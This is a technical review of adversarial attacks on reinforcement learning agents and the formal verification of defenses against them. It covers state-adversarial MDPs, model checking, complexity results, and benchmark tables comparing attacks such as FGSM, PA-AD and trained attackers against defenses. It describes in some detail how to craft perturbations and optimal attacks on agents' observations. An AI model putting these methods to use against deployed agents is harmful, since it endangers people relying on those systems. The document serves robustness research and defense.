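# Formal verification of defenses against adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents

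## Attacks on reinforcement learning agents, and what it means for a defense to hold

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward scores each step. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and StarCraft II at professional level or above, and are now applying the method to driving and mobile robots (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

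Trained agents can fail badly under adversarial attacks. In such an attack, someone deliberately changes what the agent observes, or acts in its environment, to lead it into bad decisions. A defense is anything meant to prevent this. The evidence for most defenses comes from tests against attacks their designers knew about. Formal verification instead uses proof or exhaustive computation, and how much it establishes depends on which attacks it covers.

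### The agent and its task

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to return to its dock every evening. The short route runs along the top of the stairs, where the robot falls on 5 trips in 100. The long route, through the kitchen, is safe but uses more charge. In training, the robot has learned to take the short route if its battery reads below 20 percent and the long route otherwise.

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states (here, position and charge), the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), such as one point for a clean room and minus 50 for a fall. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy.

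The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because each step involves chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, E[Σ γᵗRₜ], where Rₜ is the reward at step t. Many algorithms do this by learning a table or network Q(s, a) that estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The trained agent then picks the action with the highest Q for the state it observes, which may differ from the state it is in.

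### False observations and hostile opponents

In an observation perturbation, the attacker changes only what the agent observes. Suppose the robot vacuum's battery holds 23 percent charge, but an attacker makes the meter read 18 percent, and the robot heads for the stairs as a result. The attacker hasn't changed the battery's charge, the floor, or the wheels, so all the harm comes through the robot's own action.

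*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the standard definition of a state perturbation attack. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and shows the agent an observation from the set B_ε(s), which contains everything within distance ε of s. Distance usually means the largest change to any single input, and ε is called the attacker's budget. The agent sees only the altered observation, while in the strongest attacks the attacker also knows the agent's Q-values.

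Against a neural network there is a cheap recipe, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes how the network's training loss changes with each input, then moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

o_adv = o + ε · sign(∇ₒJ)

where o is the true observation and J the loss. It takes one gradient step and never looks ahead to later states.

ε can mean different things in different papers. Venkatesh and colleagues use it to limit the perturbation at each step separately. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) apply it to the whole episode, so the perturbations from all the steps, joined into one long vector, must have length at most ε. With Euclidean length and ε = 0.1, an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly over 100 steps can make a change of only 0.01 at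 each.

Small changes matter more for an agent than for an image classifier because mistakes accumulate. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the agent's trajectory. One evening with a false reading gives the vacuum a 5 percent chance of falling. Over thirty such evenings, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent.

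An attacker often has no access to the victim's sensors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that pedestrians and other drivers can change a driverless car's camera images only by moving about in the world, and they trained opponents to defeat a victim the same way. Such an opponent's behavior is called an adversarial policy. The victim observes the scene accurately, but the opponent's behavior misleads it. This setting has no ε, so the physics of the environment or the rules of the game limit the attacker instead.

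Wu and colleagues also list attacks on rewards, actions and the environment, and an attacker can corrupt training too. The two attacks above leave the trained policy unchanged. This makes the analysis much simpler, because the attacker then faces an ordinary decision problem in which the victim is part of the environment.

Any claim about a defense needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They wrote the guide for image classifiers, but its advice also applies to reinforcement learning agents. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The attacker may want to push a factory's production costs over a threshold, knows the weights of the policy networks,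 and can alter the observations in every state the agents visit. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker also knows how the defense works, since designers can rarely count on keeping it secret.

### Defenses in the training and defenses at run time

Some defenses change how the agent learns. Adversarial training exposes the agent to perturbed observations so that it encounters the attack before deployment. One variant periodically adds perturbed states to the stored experience the agent learns from. Another, ATLA, trains an attacker alongside the agent. This can produce a robust agent, but Venkatesh and colleagues call it resource-intensive and sometimes unstable. Regularization instead adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the policy would respond differently to two nearly identical observations. Both adversarial training and regularization produce an ordinary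 policy that needs no extra computation to run.

Reactive defenses work while the agent runs. A denoiser estimates the true observation from each one it receives and passes the estimate to the policy. Gross and colleagues count a denoiser as successful when the policy picks the action it would have picked on the clean observation, even if the reconstruction is imperfect. Denoisers also make mistakes on unperturbed observations, so an evaluation has to test the agent both with and without an attack. A detector only raises an alarm, so something else must respond, such as a fallback policy that stops the vacuum where it is. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could then keep the vacuum from docking.

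A worst-case action rule falls somewhere between the two groups. The agent considers every true state that could lie behind its observation, finds each action's lowest Q-value across those states, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Venkatesh and colleagues studied a method that uses this reasoning both in training and at run time, and they separated the effects of the two. On two versions of a small grid world and on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from the run-time rule. An agent that gathered its training data under attack but otherwise learned and acted normally did about as well under attack as one with no defense. The study covered only tiny environments and one family of methods, so the result may not carry over to large networks, but it is a reason to ask which component of a combined defense provides the protection. The rule also requires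 extra computation at every decision, and on the simpler of the two grids it made the agent too cautious when no attacker was present.

### Model checking and the induced Markov chain

Model checking exhaustively analyzes a model to compute whether a property holds, or with what probability. It requires the environment to be written out as an MDP and the property to be written in a formal language.

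An MDP lists the actions an agent could take in each state without specifying which one it takes. A fixed policy settles those choices and leaves only chance, which turns the MDP into an induced Markov chain. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC builds this chain piece by piece. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the procedure for each of them. If the attack is also fixed, the tool can easily include it by altering the observation before querying the policy. A denoiser would process the altered observation before the policy receives it.

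The induced chain can be much smaller than the full MDP. One factory-scheduling problem that Gross and colleagues checked has 10,331,493 states as an MDP, too many for the model checker Storm to handle on their machine. When they checked whether all jobs get done, the chain induced by their trained agents had 11,629 states, which Storm could handle.

The properties are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). F stands for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until", and P introduces a probability. Here are three properties, with their readings:

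- `P<=0.01 [ F fall ]`: the probability that the robot ever falls is at most 0.01.
- `P>=0.98 [ F<=100 docked ]`: with probability at least 0.98, the robot reaches its dock within 100 steps.
- `P=? [ !train1_arrived U train2_arrived ]`: what is the probability that train 2 arrives before train 1 does?

Gross and colleagues use a property like the last one to argue for PCTL over rewards, because they consider rewards too coarse to express the order of events.

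The vacuum model covers thirty evenings, each ending with the battery at 23 percent. With unaltered readings, the robot always goes through the kitchen, so the probability of a fall is 0 and the first property holds. An attack that subtracts 5 points from every reading changes the chain, raising the probability of a fall to about 0.79, and the property fails. Neither probability is estimated by simulation, so neither has a sampling error.

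A model checker can also analyze an MDP in which some choices are still open. According to PRISM's *Property Specification*, the manual of another widely used model checker, a bound must then hold for every way of making those choices. The user can also ask for the smallest or largest probability that any of them gives, written Pmin and Pmax. If the agent's choices are open, the Pmin of a fall is the lowest probability of falling that any policy could achieve. If the policy is fixed and the false readings are open, Pmax is the highest probability of a fall that any attacker could cause.

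### Three things "the defense holds" can mean

R(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π under attack ν, where π includes any denoiser or detector. The weakest claim is that R(π, ν) stays above some acceptable level for one given attack ν. This claim can be true but nearly useless. If a tester adds 5 points to the vacuum's battery reading every evening, the robot reads 28 percent, goes through the kitchen and never falls. The policy holds against that attack, but subtracting 5 points still sends the robot along the stairs. Model checking can make this kind of result exact, but the result still covers only the given attack.

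A much stronger claim is that the return stays above the level for every attack ν that keeps its false observations inside B_ε(s). *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) states this as a limit on damage, where no allowed attacker can lower the expected return by more than a chosen amount Δ. If the vacuum's true charge is 23 percent and ε = 3 points, the reading lies between 20 and 26. It is never below 20, so the robot goes through the kitchen under every allowed attack. At ε = 4 the claim is false, because an attack can lower the reading to 19.

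*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates stepwise guarantees from multi-step ones. A stepwise guarantee might be that no perturbation changes the action in a particular state. This does not by itself limit the loss over a whole run if the action can change in some other state. Yang and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work for this limitation.

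A bound on observations does not prove that a defense holds against every opponent strategy. If a second robot stands in the kitchen doorway, the vacuum may turn toward the stairs even though every sensor reading is true and the 3-point proof still holds. Whether the defense holds against every strategy depends on the best response, the opponent strategy that does best against this one policy. If that strategy cannot push the return below the acceptable level, no other can. The standard measure is exploitability, which is how much a best response gains over the value of the game under perfect play.

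Testing alone cannot establish a claim about all attacks. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for failures is far more likely to find one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares evaluating a defense to proving a theorem, where it is easy to write a wrong proof. Testers can try adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks built after the defense is completely specified, with knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model.

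Some adaptive tests fall short of that standard. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a detector aimed mainly at agents with a hidden trigger planted during training. In the video game Breakout, the detector still scored 0.837 against an adaptive attack, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the attack's trigger was optimized against an earlier version of the detector, and the score is for an updated one. The paper suggests that the trigger had overfitted to the earlier version. An attacker with access to the updated version might do better.

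### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

For a fixed agent and threat model, the main quantity of interest is the worst-case return, which is the lowest R(π, ν) over all allowed attacks ν. It is usually infeasible to compute exactly for a neural network policy, but upper and lower bounds can narrow its possible range.

In a hypothetical example, a defended agent earns an expected return of 100 when nobody attacks it. The best known attack reduces this to 60, and a proof shows that no allowed attack can reduce it below 20. Since the known attack is itself allowed, the agent's worst-case expected return is somewhere between 20 and 60.

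A stronger attack might lower the upper bound on the worst-case return from 60 to 45, and a tighter proof might raise the lower bound from 20 to 35. If a defense brings the return under an attack designed for the undefended agent back up to 90, the worst case may not have changed. That result gives an upper bound of 90, which is weaker than the existing bound of 60. A low proved bound is not evidence that the agent is fragile, because the proof method may be crude. For the probability of a bad event, such as a collision, the bounds are reversed, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst case and a proof gives an upper bound.

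Yang and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The state is a single number that starts at 1. The policy outputs the number it observes, the reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that same sum plus noise that averages zero. The attacker may shift each observation by up to 0.5, and the run lasts two steps. Without an attack, the agent earns 1 + 1 and then 2 + 2, for a total of 6. Two sample attacks reduce the total to 5.9 and 5.1.

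The proof calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. The first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second observation, and therefore the second action, lies in [1, 3]. The second reward is therefore at least 1.5 + 1, and the total is at least 4. Here the bound is exact, because an attacker who lowers both observations by the full 0.5 reduces the total to 4. Running only the two sample attacks would have given a worst case of 5.1. In longer tasks with neural networks, the intervals widen at every step, and the proved bound can be far below the lowest total an attacker could cause.

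The two bounds enclose the same quantity only if they refer to the same agent, the same measure of return and compatible budgets. Because a larger ε can only make the worst case worse, an attack at a small budget and a proof at a larger one enclose the worst case for both budgets. If the attack has the larger budget, as it often does in published work, the bounds don't enclose the worst case for either budget. In their experiments on simulated walking robots, Yang and colleagues attack at ε = 0.05 or 0.075 and certify at ε = 1/255, about 0.004, because tight proofs over many steps are so hard to get.

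## Theory: the attacker's best attack and the defender's best policy

In a small model with known probabilities, anyone can compute the best attack on a fixed policy exactly, which also gives the policy's worst-case return. Finding the best policy to defend with is far harder, and in some models no best policy exists. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proved the basic results, using a model called the state-adversarial MDP.

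### The state-adversarial MDP

A state-adversarial MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a set of states B(s) for each state s. When the true state is s, the attacker picks a state ŝ from B(s) and shows it to the agent. The agent samples its action from π(a | ŝ), but the environment transitions from s. B(s) is usually the ball B_ε(s), but it can be any set of states, such as the neighboring squares on a grid.

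Take a memoryless policy π, meaning one whose action depends only on the current observation. Let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the best attack. Zhang and colleagues show that V satisfies this Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The shown state ŝ appears only in the policy because it affects only the action. The true state s determines the reward and the next state. The minimum represents the attacker choosing the ŝ that gives the agent the lowest return, including immediate and future rewards.

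One can solve the equation by starting with V(s) = 0 for every state, computing the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the new V, and repeating. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error starts at 100 or less, and about 920 sweeps bring it below 0.01.

### Why attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP

The same problem looks familiar from the attacker's side. The attacker also makes a sequence of decisions under chance, and its decision problem has all the parts of an MDP:

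- The state is the true state s.
- The available actions are the states ŝ in B(s) that the attacker may show.
- The probability of moving to s′ after showing ŝ is Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a).
- The reward is the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed, −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) R(s, a).

The victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, as another source of fixed probabilities. Suppose the robot vacuum's battery is at 23 percent and ε is 5 points. The attacker can choose any whole-number reading from 18 to 28. Readings of 18 and 19 send the robot along the stairs, and the other nine send it through the kitchen. The attacker is therefore choosing between the stairs, with a 5 percent chance of a fall, and the kitchen, with none.

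Standard facts about MDPs now apply to attacks. In a finite model, against a memoryless policy, there is always a best attack that needs no randomness, depends only on the current true state, and is best from every starting state. A model checker can solve the same problem by making the choice of false readings nondeterministic and computing Pmax.

When an environment has too many states to list, an attacker can still use reinforcement learning to approximate the best attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained attackers against two simulated walking robots, using only black-box access to the victim. Earlier strong attacks had made the robots stop moving, while the trained attackers made them walk in the wrong direction, for a large negative return. Because training only approximates the best attack,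 this return is only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

### A model with no best policy

The defender wants a policy whose return under the best attack against it is as high as possible from every state. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that achieves the highest return from every state. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020, with a three-state example, that this is not always true under attack.

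In each of the states S1, S2 and S3, the agent can stay or move to the next state, and S3 leads back to S1. It earns 1 for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
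| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under its best attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move with equal probability, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, under attack | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

The policy that is optimal without an attacker earns no reward under attack. The attacker shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent moves. Any deterministic policy that reacts differently to different observations fails in the same way. The two deterministic policies that ignore the observation both earn less from S1 than the coin flip does. Randomness can therefore help a defender, although it never helps in an ordinary MDP.

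No memoryless policy, deterministic or random, is best from all three states. To be best from all three, a policy would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from S2 and S3, so it could never move in those states. Because the attacker can show any observation there, the policy would have to stay on every observation. It would then earn 0 from S1, where the coin flip earns 50.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. The best attack lowers the return by at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed observation can cause. They measure the change as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and

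α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R|

The coin-flip policy never changes its probabilities, so an attack can't lower its reward. For most other policies the limit is weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 100 in discounted reward. The limit is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005 in every state. The theorem has been more useful as a justification for regularization, which the defense SA-DQN uses.

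### What memory adds

Both negative results concern memoryless policies, and a small change to the example shows how much memory can help. Suppose every run starts in S1. An agent that remembers only whether it has already moved can move once and then stay forever, earning 1 at every step for a return of 100. It ignores its observations, so no attack can affect it.

A memoryless policy can't do this. The attacker can show it the same state at every step, so that it has the same chance of moving each time. Its return is highest, at about 60.7, when that chance is about 10 percent.

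Zhang et al. (2021) give an example on a grid with a target and several traps. The victim's policy is exactly optimal when there is no attacker and uses no neural network, so approximation errors play no part. The attacker repeatedly drives the victim into a trap by shifting the observed position one square at a time. A policy that uses the history of observations withstands this attack, but it is a response to one fixed attack, and an attacker who knew about it could prepare another.

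When the attack is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities, and the agent has to infer the state from its past observations and actions. The best policy therefore generally depends on this history.

A real attacker may respond to the defense. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) therefore describes the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker sees it before picking the best attack on it. Because the defender never sees the true state, the game is partially observed. The defender can't solve it one state at a time, since the same observation may come from several states.

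### How hard each side's problem is

McMahan, Wu and colleagues worked out the computational complexity of finding the best attack and the best defense in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their attacker can change the observation, the true state, the action, the reward, or any combination of these. They divide each time step into four smaller steps, one for each point where the attacker can interfere, and the attacker's state records what has happened so far within the full step. The discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), so that four small steps discount rewards as much as one full step.

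The attacker's problem is again an MDP, with size polynomial in the size of the original model. An attacker who knows the model and the victim's memoryless policy can therefore compute a best attack in polynomial time, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker does not alter them. An attacker who knows neither the model nor the policy can learn a near-optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

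Finding the defender's best policy is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This remains true if the defender accepts an approximate answer, and if both sides use only memoryless strategies.

The proof starts from any POMDP in which each state s produces a single observation o(s), and lets B(s) contain only o(s). The attacker then has no choice, so finding the best defense is the same as solving the POMDP, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard. The hidden state therefore makes the problem hard even when the attacker has no decisions to make. However, the proof relies on sets B(s) that may leave out the true state, while a ball B_ε(s) always includes it. This argument alone therefore doesn't settle how hard the problem is for the attacks that most experiments use.

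The defender's problem is much easier if the attacker can't falsify observations. McMahan and colleagues prove that, under the same condition on rewards, a defender who sees the true state can find an optimal policy in polynomial time against an attacker who wants only to minimize the defender's return. For runs of limited length, the defender can work backwards from the last step. At each state it tries every action, computes the attacker's best reply, and keeps the action that leaves it best off.

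They illustrate attack and defense on a 10 × 10 grid with lava, where the attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The ordinary optimal policy earns 3 without an attack and −100 under the attacker's most damaging false observations. The computed defense passes between the two regions and still earns 3. This example is easy for the defender because the agent can avoid the attacker altogether without losing any reward.

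### Conditions under which a best policy exists

Dropping the requirement that a policy be best from every state avoids the problem in the three-state example. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) fix the probability of each starting state and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return, averaged over those starts. They prove that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions, because the worst-case return changes continuously with the policy's probabilities and the set of possible policies is closed and bounded. Their theorem covers teams of agents, with a single agent as the simplest case.

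This policy depends on the starting probabilities. If the three-state model starts in each state equally often, "always stay" is best, with an average of 66.7. If the model always starts in S1, "always stay" earns nothing, and the best memoryless policy moves about 10 percent of the time. A defender who has the starting probabilities wrong may therefore choose a poor policy. The theorem also gives no efficient way to find the best policy, and the NP-hardness result still applies.

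Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, keep the stronger demand and restrict the model instead. Their consistency assumption is that every observation in B_ε(s) has the same optimal action as s. Under this assumption, the policy that is optimal without an attacker is also optimal under attack, from every state. The attacker can't change that policy's actions, so it earns the same return as it would without an attacker. No other policy can earn more, because a policy under attack is still a way of choosing actions in the original MDP.

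The three-state example violates the assumption because the attacker can make S1 look like S2, and the two have different optimal actions. But Li and colleagues prove that, if the optimal Q-values are continuous almost everywhere, the assumption fails only within ε of states where two actions tie for best or where the Q-values jump. They put this set's size at around ε^d in a d-dimensional state space, which is very small.

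That estimate looks too optimistic. Where the best action changes from one region to the next, the boundary is normally a surface, and the band of exceptions around it shrinks only in proportion to ε. The estimate would be right if ties occurred only at isolated points. Even a small band can matter a great deal if the agent is often inside it. Suppose the vacuum's 20 percent rule is optimal and ε is 3 points. The exceptions are then charges from 17 to just under 23, or 6 percent of the scale, but a robot that finishes every evening at 22 percent is in the band every time it chooses a route home.

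A follow-up paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), builds the assumption into the threat model by letting the attacker show only those states in B(s) that share the optimal action of s. A deterministic robust policy then always exists, and it is again the ordinary optimal one. But this rule excludes exactly the attacks that could hurt an optimal agent, and a real attacker has no reason to follow it. The paper argues from theory and from tests with gradient attacks that the excluded cases are negligible in complex tasks. An evaluator would need to check this for the specific task.

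Trained agents can fail easily even if the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. Li and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that this happens because a neural network only approximates the optimal Q-values, and a small average error isn't enough to make the agent robust. They construct a case where the average error is arbitrarily small and the agent acts optimally in nearly every state, yet almost every state has a harmful observation within ε. This can happen when the error occurs in narrow spikes that lie close enough together. A small maximum error prevents it in their example, so their method, CAR-DQN, trains on an approximation of the maximum error.

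Even then, training may not reach the robust policy. Policy-gradient training improves a policy in small steps. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) proves that, against the strongest attacker, this training approaches a policy where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be the best policy overall. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, ordinary training gave a return of 5,048 without an attack and −213 under the worst of six attacks. Training against the attacker gave 1,412 and 1,079 respectively. In theory, one policy could be best both with and without an attack if the attacker can't change the optimal action, but neither method found it.

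### Why a defense's memory enlarges the state

A reactive defense without memory fits into the attacker's MDP. A denoiser d that cleans each observation separately replaces π(a | ŝ) with π(a | d(ŝ)), which is another memoryless policy, so the evaluator can compute the best attack on the denoiser and policy together as before.

Many reactive defenses also use past observations. The one that Sun and Zheng designed keeps a set M of all the true states that fit what the agent has seen and done. After each action it works out which states the agent could have reached from M, then keeps those that lie within ε of the new observation:

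Mₜ₊₁ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, aₜ) > 0 for some s in Mₜ } ∩ B_ε(ŝₜ₊₁)

Suppose the vacuum has a denoiser that keeps such a set and passes its midpoint to the policy. The attacker's budget is 5 points, and cleaning a room uses exactly 2 points of charge. The true charge is 25 before the last room and 23 after it. The attacker plans to show 18 after that room, which would send an undefended vacuum to the stairs.

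If the attacker shows 28 before the room, the charge is between 23 and 33, and after cleaning it is between 21 and 31. The reading of 18 limits it to between 13 and 23. Only 21 to 23 fits both readings, so the denoiser passes on 22 and the robot goes through the kitchen. If the attacker instead shows 20 before the room, the charge is between 15 and 25, and after cleaning it is between 13 and 23. The reading of 18 gives the same range, so the denoiser passes on 18 and the robot takes the stairs.

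In both cases the true charge is 23 and the reading is 18, but the robot acts differently. The true state and the current observation no longer determine the action, so the MDP on true states no longer correctly describes the attacker's problem. The best attack may also need preparation. The reading of 20 does no harm when it is shown, and only serves to make the later reading believable.

The remedy is to include the defense's memory m in the state. In an appendix, McMahan and colleagues rebuild the attacker's MDP with pairs (m, s) as its states, where s is the true state. When the attacker shows the agent ŝ, the agent takes action a with probability π(a | m, ŝ), and the true state and memory are updated. The best attack still solves an MDP, but it can now depend on the defense's memory as well as the true state.

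The amount of computation depends on the kind of memory. A detector that switches permanently to a fallback policy after its first alarm has to remember only whether the alarm has gone off, which at most doubles the number of states. A denoiser that stores the last three battery readings, each a whole number from 0 to 100, has 101³ possible memories, or about a million. Pairing these with the 101 possible charges gives about 104 million states. A defense that stores a set of possible states can have up to 2ⁿ memories in a model with n states. An analysis can leave out any pairs of state and memory that no attack can reach. McMahan and colleagues describe the computation as polynomial in the size of a table that lists the policy's response to every history, but that table grows exponentially with the length of the history.

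For large environments, Sun and Zheng replace the exact set with the predictions of a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of numbers. An exact analysis would also have to track those numbers, which have too many possible values to list. Unlike the exact set, the predicted set may also miss the true state. Sun and Zheng left open how to build a strong attacker that manipulates the defense's belief. Venkatesh and colleagues have since tested the exact version on a small grid against trained attackers, some of which could observe the set.

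*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets defenses that check observations against earlier ones. Its attack generates false images that plausibly continue what the agent has recently seen. In one version, a car approaching a crosswalk sees a consistent series of images in which it has already crossed, so it drives on. These images can lie well outside any small ε-ball, so a proof for B_ε(s) wouldn't cover them even if it tracked the defense's memory perfectly.

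When the memory is too large to track, an evaluator can still bound the worst-case return. Running any attack that depends only on the true state against the complete defense gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, the evaluator can assume that the attacker also chooses the contents of the memory at every step, which makes it stronger than any real attacker. In the vacuum example, this attacker could always make the reading of 18 believable, even after a reading of 28, so the bound would not reflect the protection that the memory provides.

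## Experiments with perturbed observations

An attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so a defended agent's test score is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong. Over the past decade, researchers have built stronger attacks, and agents that had looked robust have scored much lower against them.

### From one gradient step to a trained attacker

Huang, Papernot and colleagues introduced observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). They used the fast gradient sign method from image classification to make the agent's preferred action less likely. Later papers call this attack MinBest.

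Even this simple attack does a lot of damage to an undefended agent. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports tests on an agent that wins every point at the Atari game Pong, for a score of 21. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.0002, random noise had no effect, while MinBest cut the score to −10. This ε is about a twentieth of one gray level in an ordinary 8-bit image. A picture on a screen could not show so small a change, so an attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software.

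The same paper introduced a stronger attack, PA-AD, which has two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, observes the true state and picks the action to trick the victim into taking. An "actor" then searches B_ε(s) for the image that pushes the victim hardest toward that action. The director chooses among only a handful of actions, so it can learn to plan ahead. The paper proves that an optimal director with an exact actor gives an optimal attack. At the same tiny budget, PA-AD reduced the Pong agent's score to −21, the lowest possible.

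The trained attacker from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues left this Pong agent with a score of 20. In theory, this attacker can also find the best attack, but it has to choose a change for every pixel, and it didn't learn to do so in the training time allowed. A tester who tried only this attacker would have found the agent almost perfectly robust, even though it had no defense.

### One defended agent under six attacks

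Zhang and colleagues tested an agent defended with SA-PPO, which adds a regularization penalty to the standard training algorithm PPO. The agent controlled Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that observes 111 numbers and earns reward for moving forward. They ran six attacks, each with a budget of ε = 0.15, and averaged the results of each over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Undefended PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
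| None | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Critic attack | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Snooping | 3,668 | 4,079 |
| Robust Sarsa | 268 | 3,412 |
| Trained attacker | −872 | 2,511 |

The critic attack follows the gradient of a value estimate. Robust Sarsa first learns a more reliable value estimate for the victim and then uses it in the attack. Snooping works without access to the victim's network.

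SA-PPO scored higher under the first three attacks than under none, so someone who tested only those three could have concluded that attacks did not reduce its return. The trained attacker reduced it by 41 percent. Maximal action difference is a particularly misleading test of SA-PPO because it searches for the observation that changes the agent's action most, and SA-PPO's training penalizes exactly that change. The attack was almost useless against SA-PPO, although it was strong against the undefended agent.

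The regularization still helped a great deal, since the undefended agent's return was negative. But 2,511 may not be SA-PPO's worst case either. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports a return of −2,580 under PA-AD for an undefended Ant agent with the same unattacked score, far below the −872 in the table.

How well adversarial training works also depends on the strength of the attack. An Ant agent trained against the critic attack fell to −672 under the strongest of the six attacks, little better than no defense. On two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, the agent trained this way had a lower worst score than the undefended one. Zhang and colleagues got their best Ant result, 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the strongest one, by combining training alongside a learned attacker (ATLA) with regularization and a recurrent network that remembers past observations. ATLA with an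 ordinary network and no regularization scored only 33 under attack.

This evaluation was more careful than most. For each method, they trained 21 agents, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. The worst score is the lowest across hundreds of separate attackers.

### Cleaning observations with a diffusion model

Two later defenses try to repair the observation before the policy acts on it. Both use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a clean observation x₀ in many small steps:

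xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) · xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ · noise

Here βᵢ sets how much noise is added at step i. The network learns to predict the noise, so it can reverse the process and turn a noisy input into something that resembles its clean training data.

Yang and Xu's DMBP (2024) denoises observations with a diffusion model that uses the recent history as well as the current observation. The history helps in Pong, for example, because the last few frames largely determine where the ball can be now.

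*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that DMBP's users must set the number of diffusion steps by hand, and that the right number depends on the type and size of the noise. The researchers tried a range of settings at test time and reported DMBP's best results. A real defender has to fix the setting before the attacker chooses the noise.

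DP-DQN, from Sun and Zheng, adds a pessimistic policy. They observe that small changes to individual pixels mostly produce screens the game could never show. Their diffusion model, trained on valid screens, moves such an image back toward a valid one and doesn't require the value of ε. The agent treats the cleaned images as possible true states and applies the worst-case action rule to them. This caution lowers the score when there is no attack. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the agent scored 28.8 without an attack on the road-crossing game Freeway, compared with 34 for an ordinary agent.

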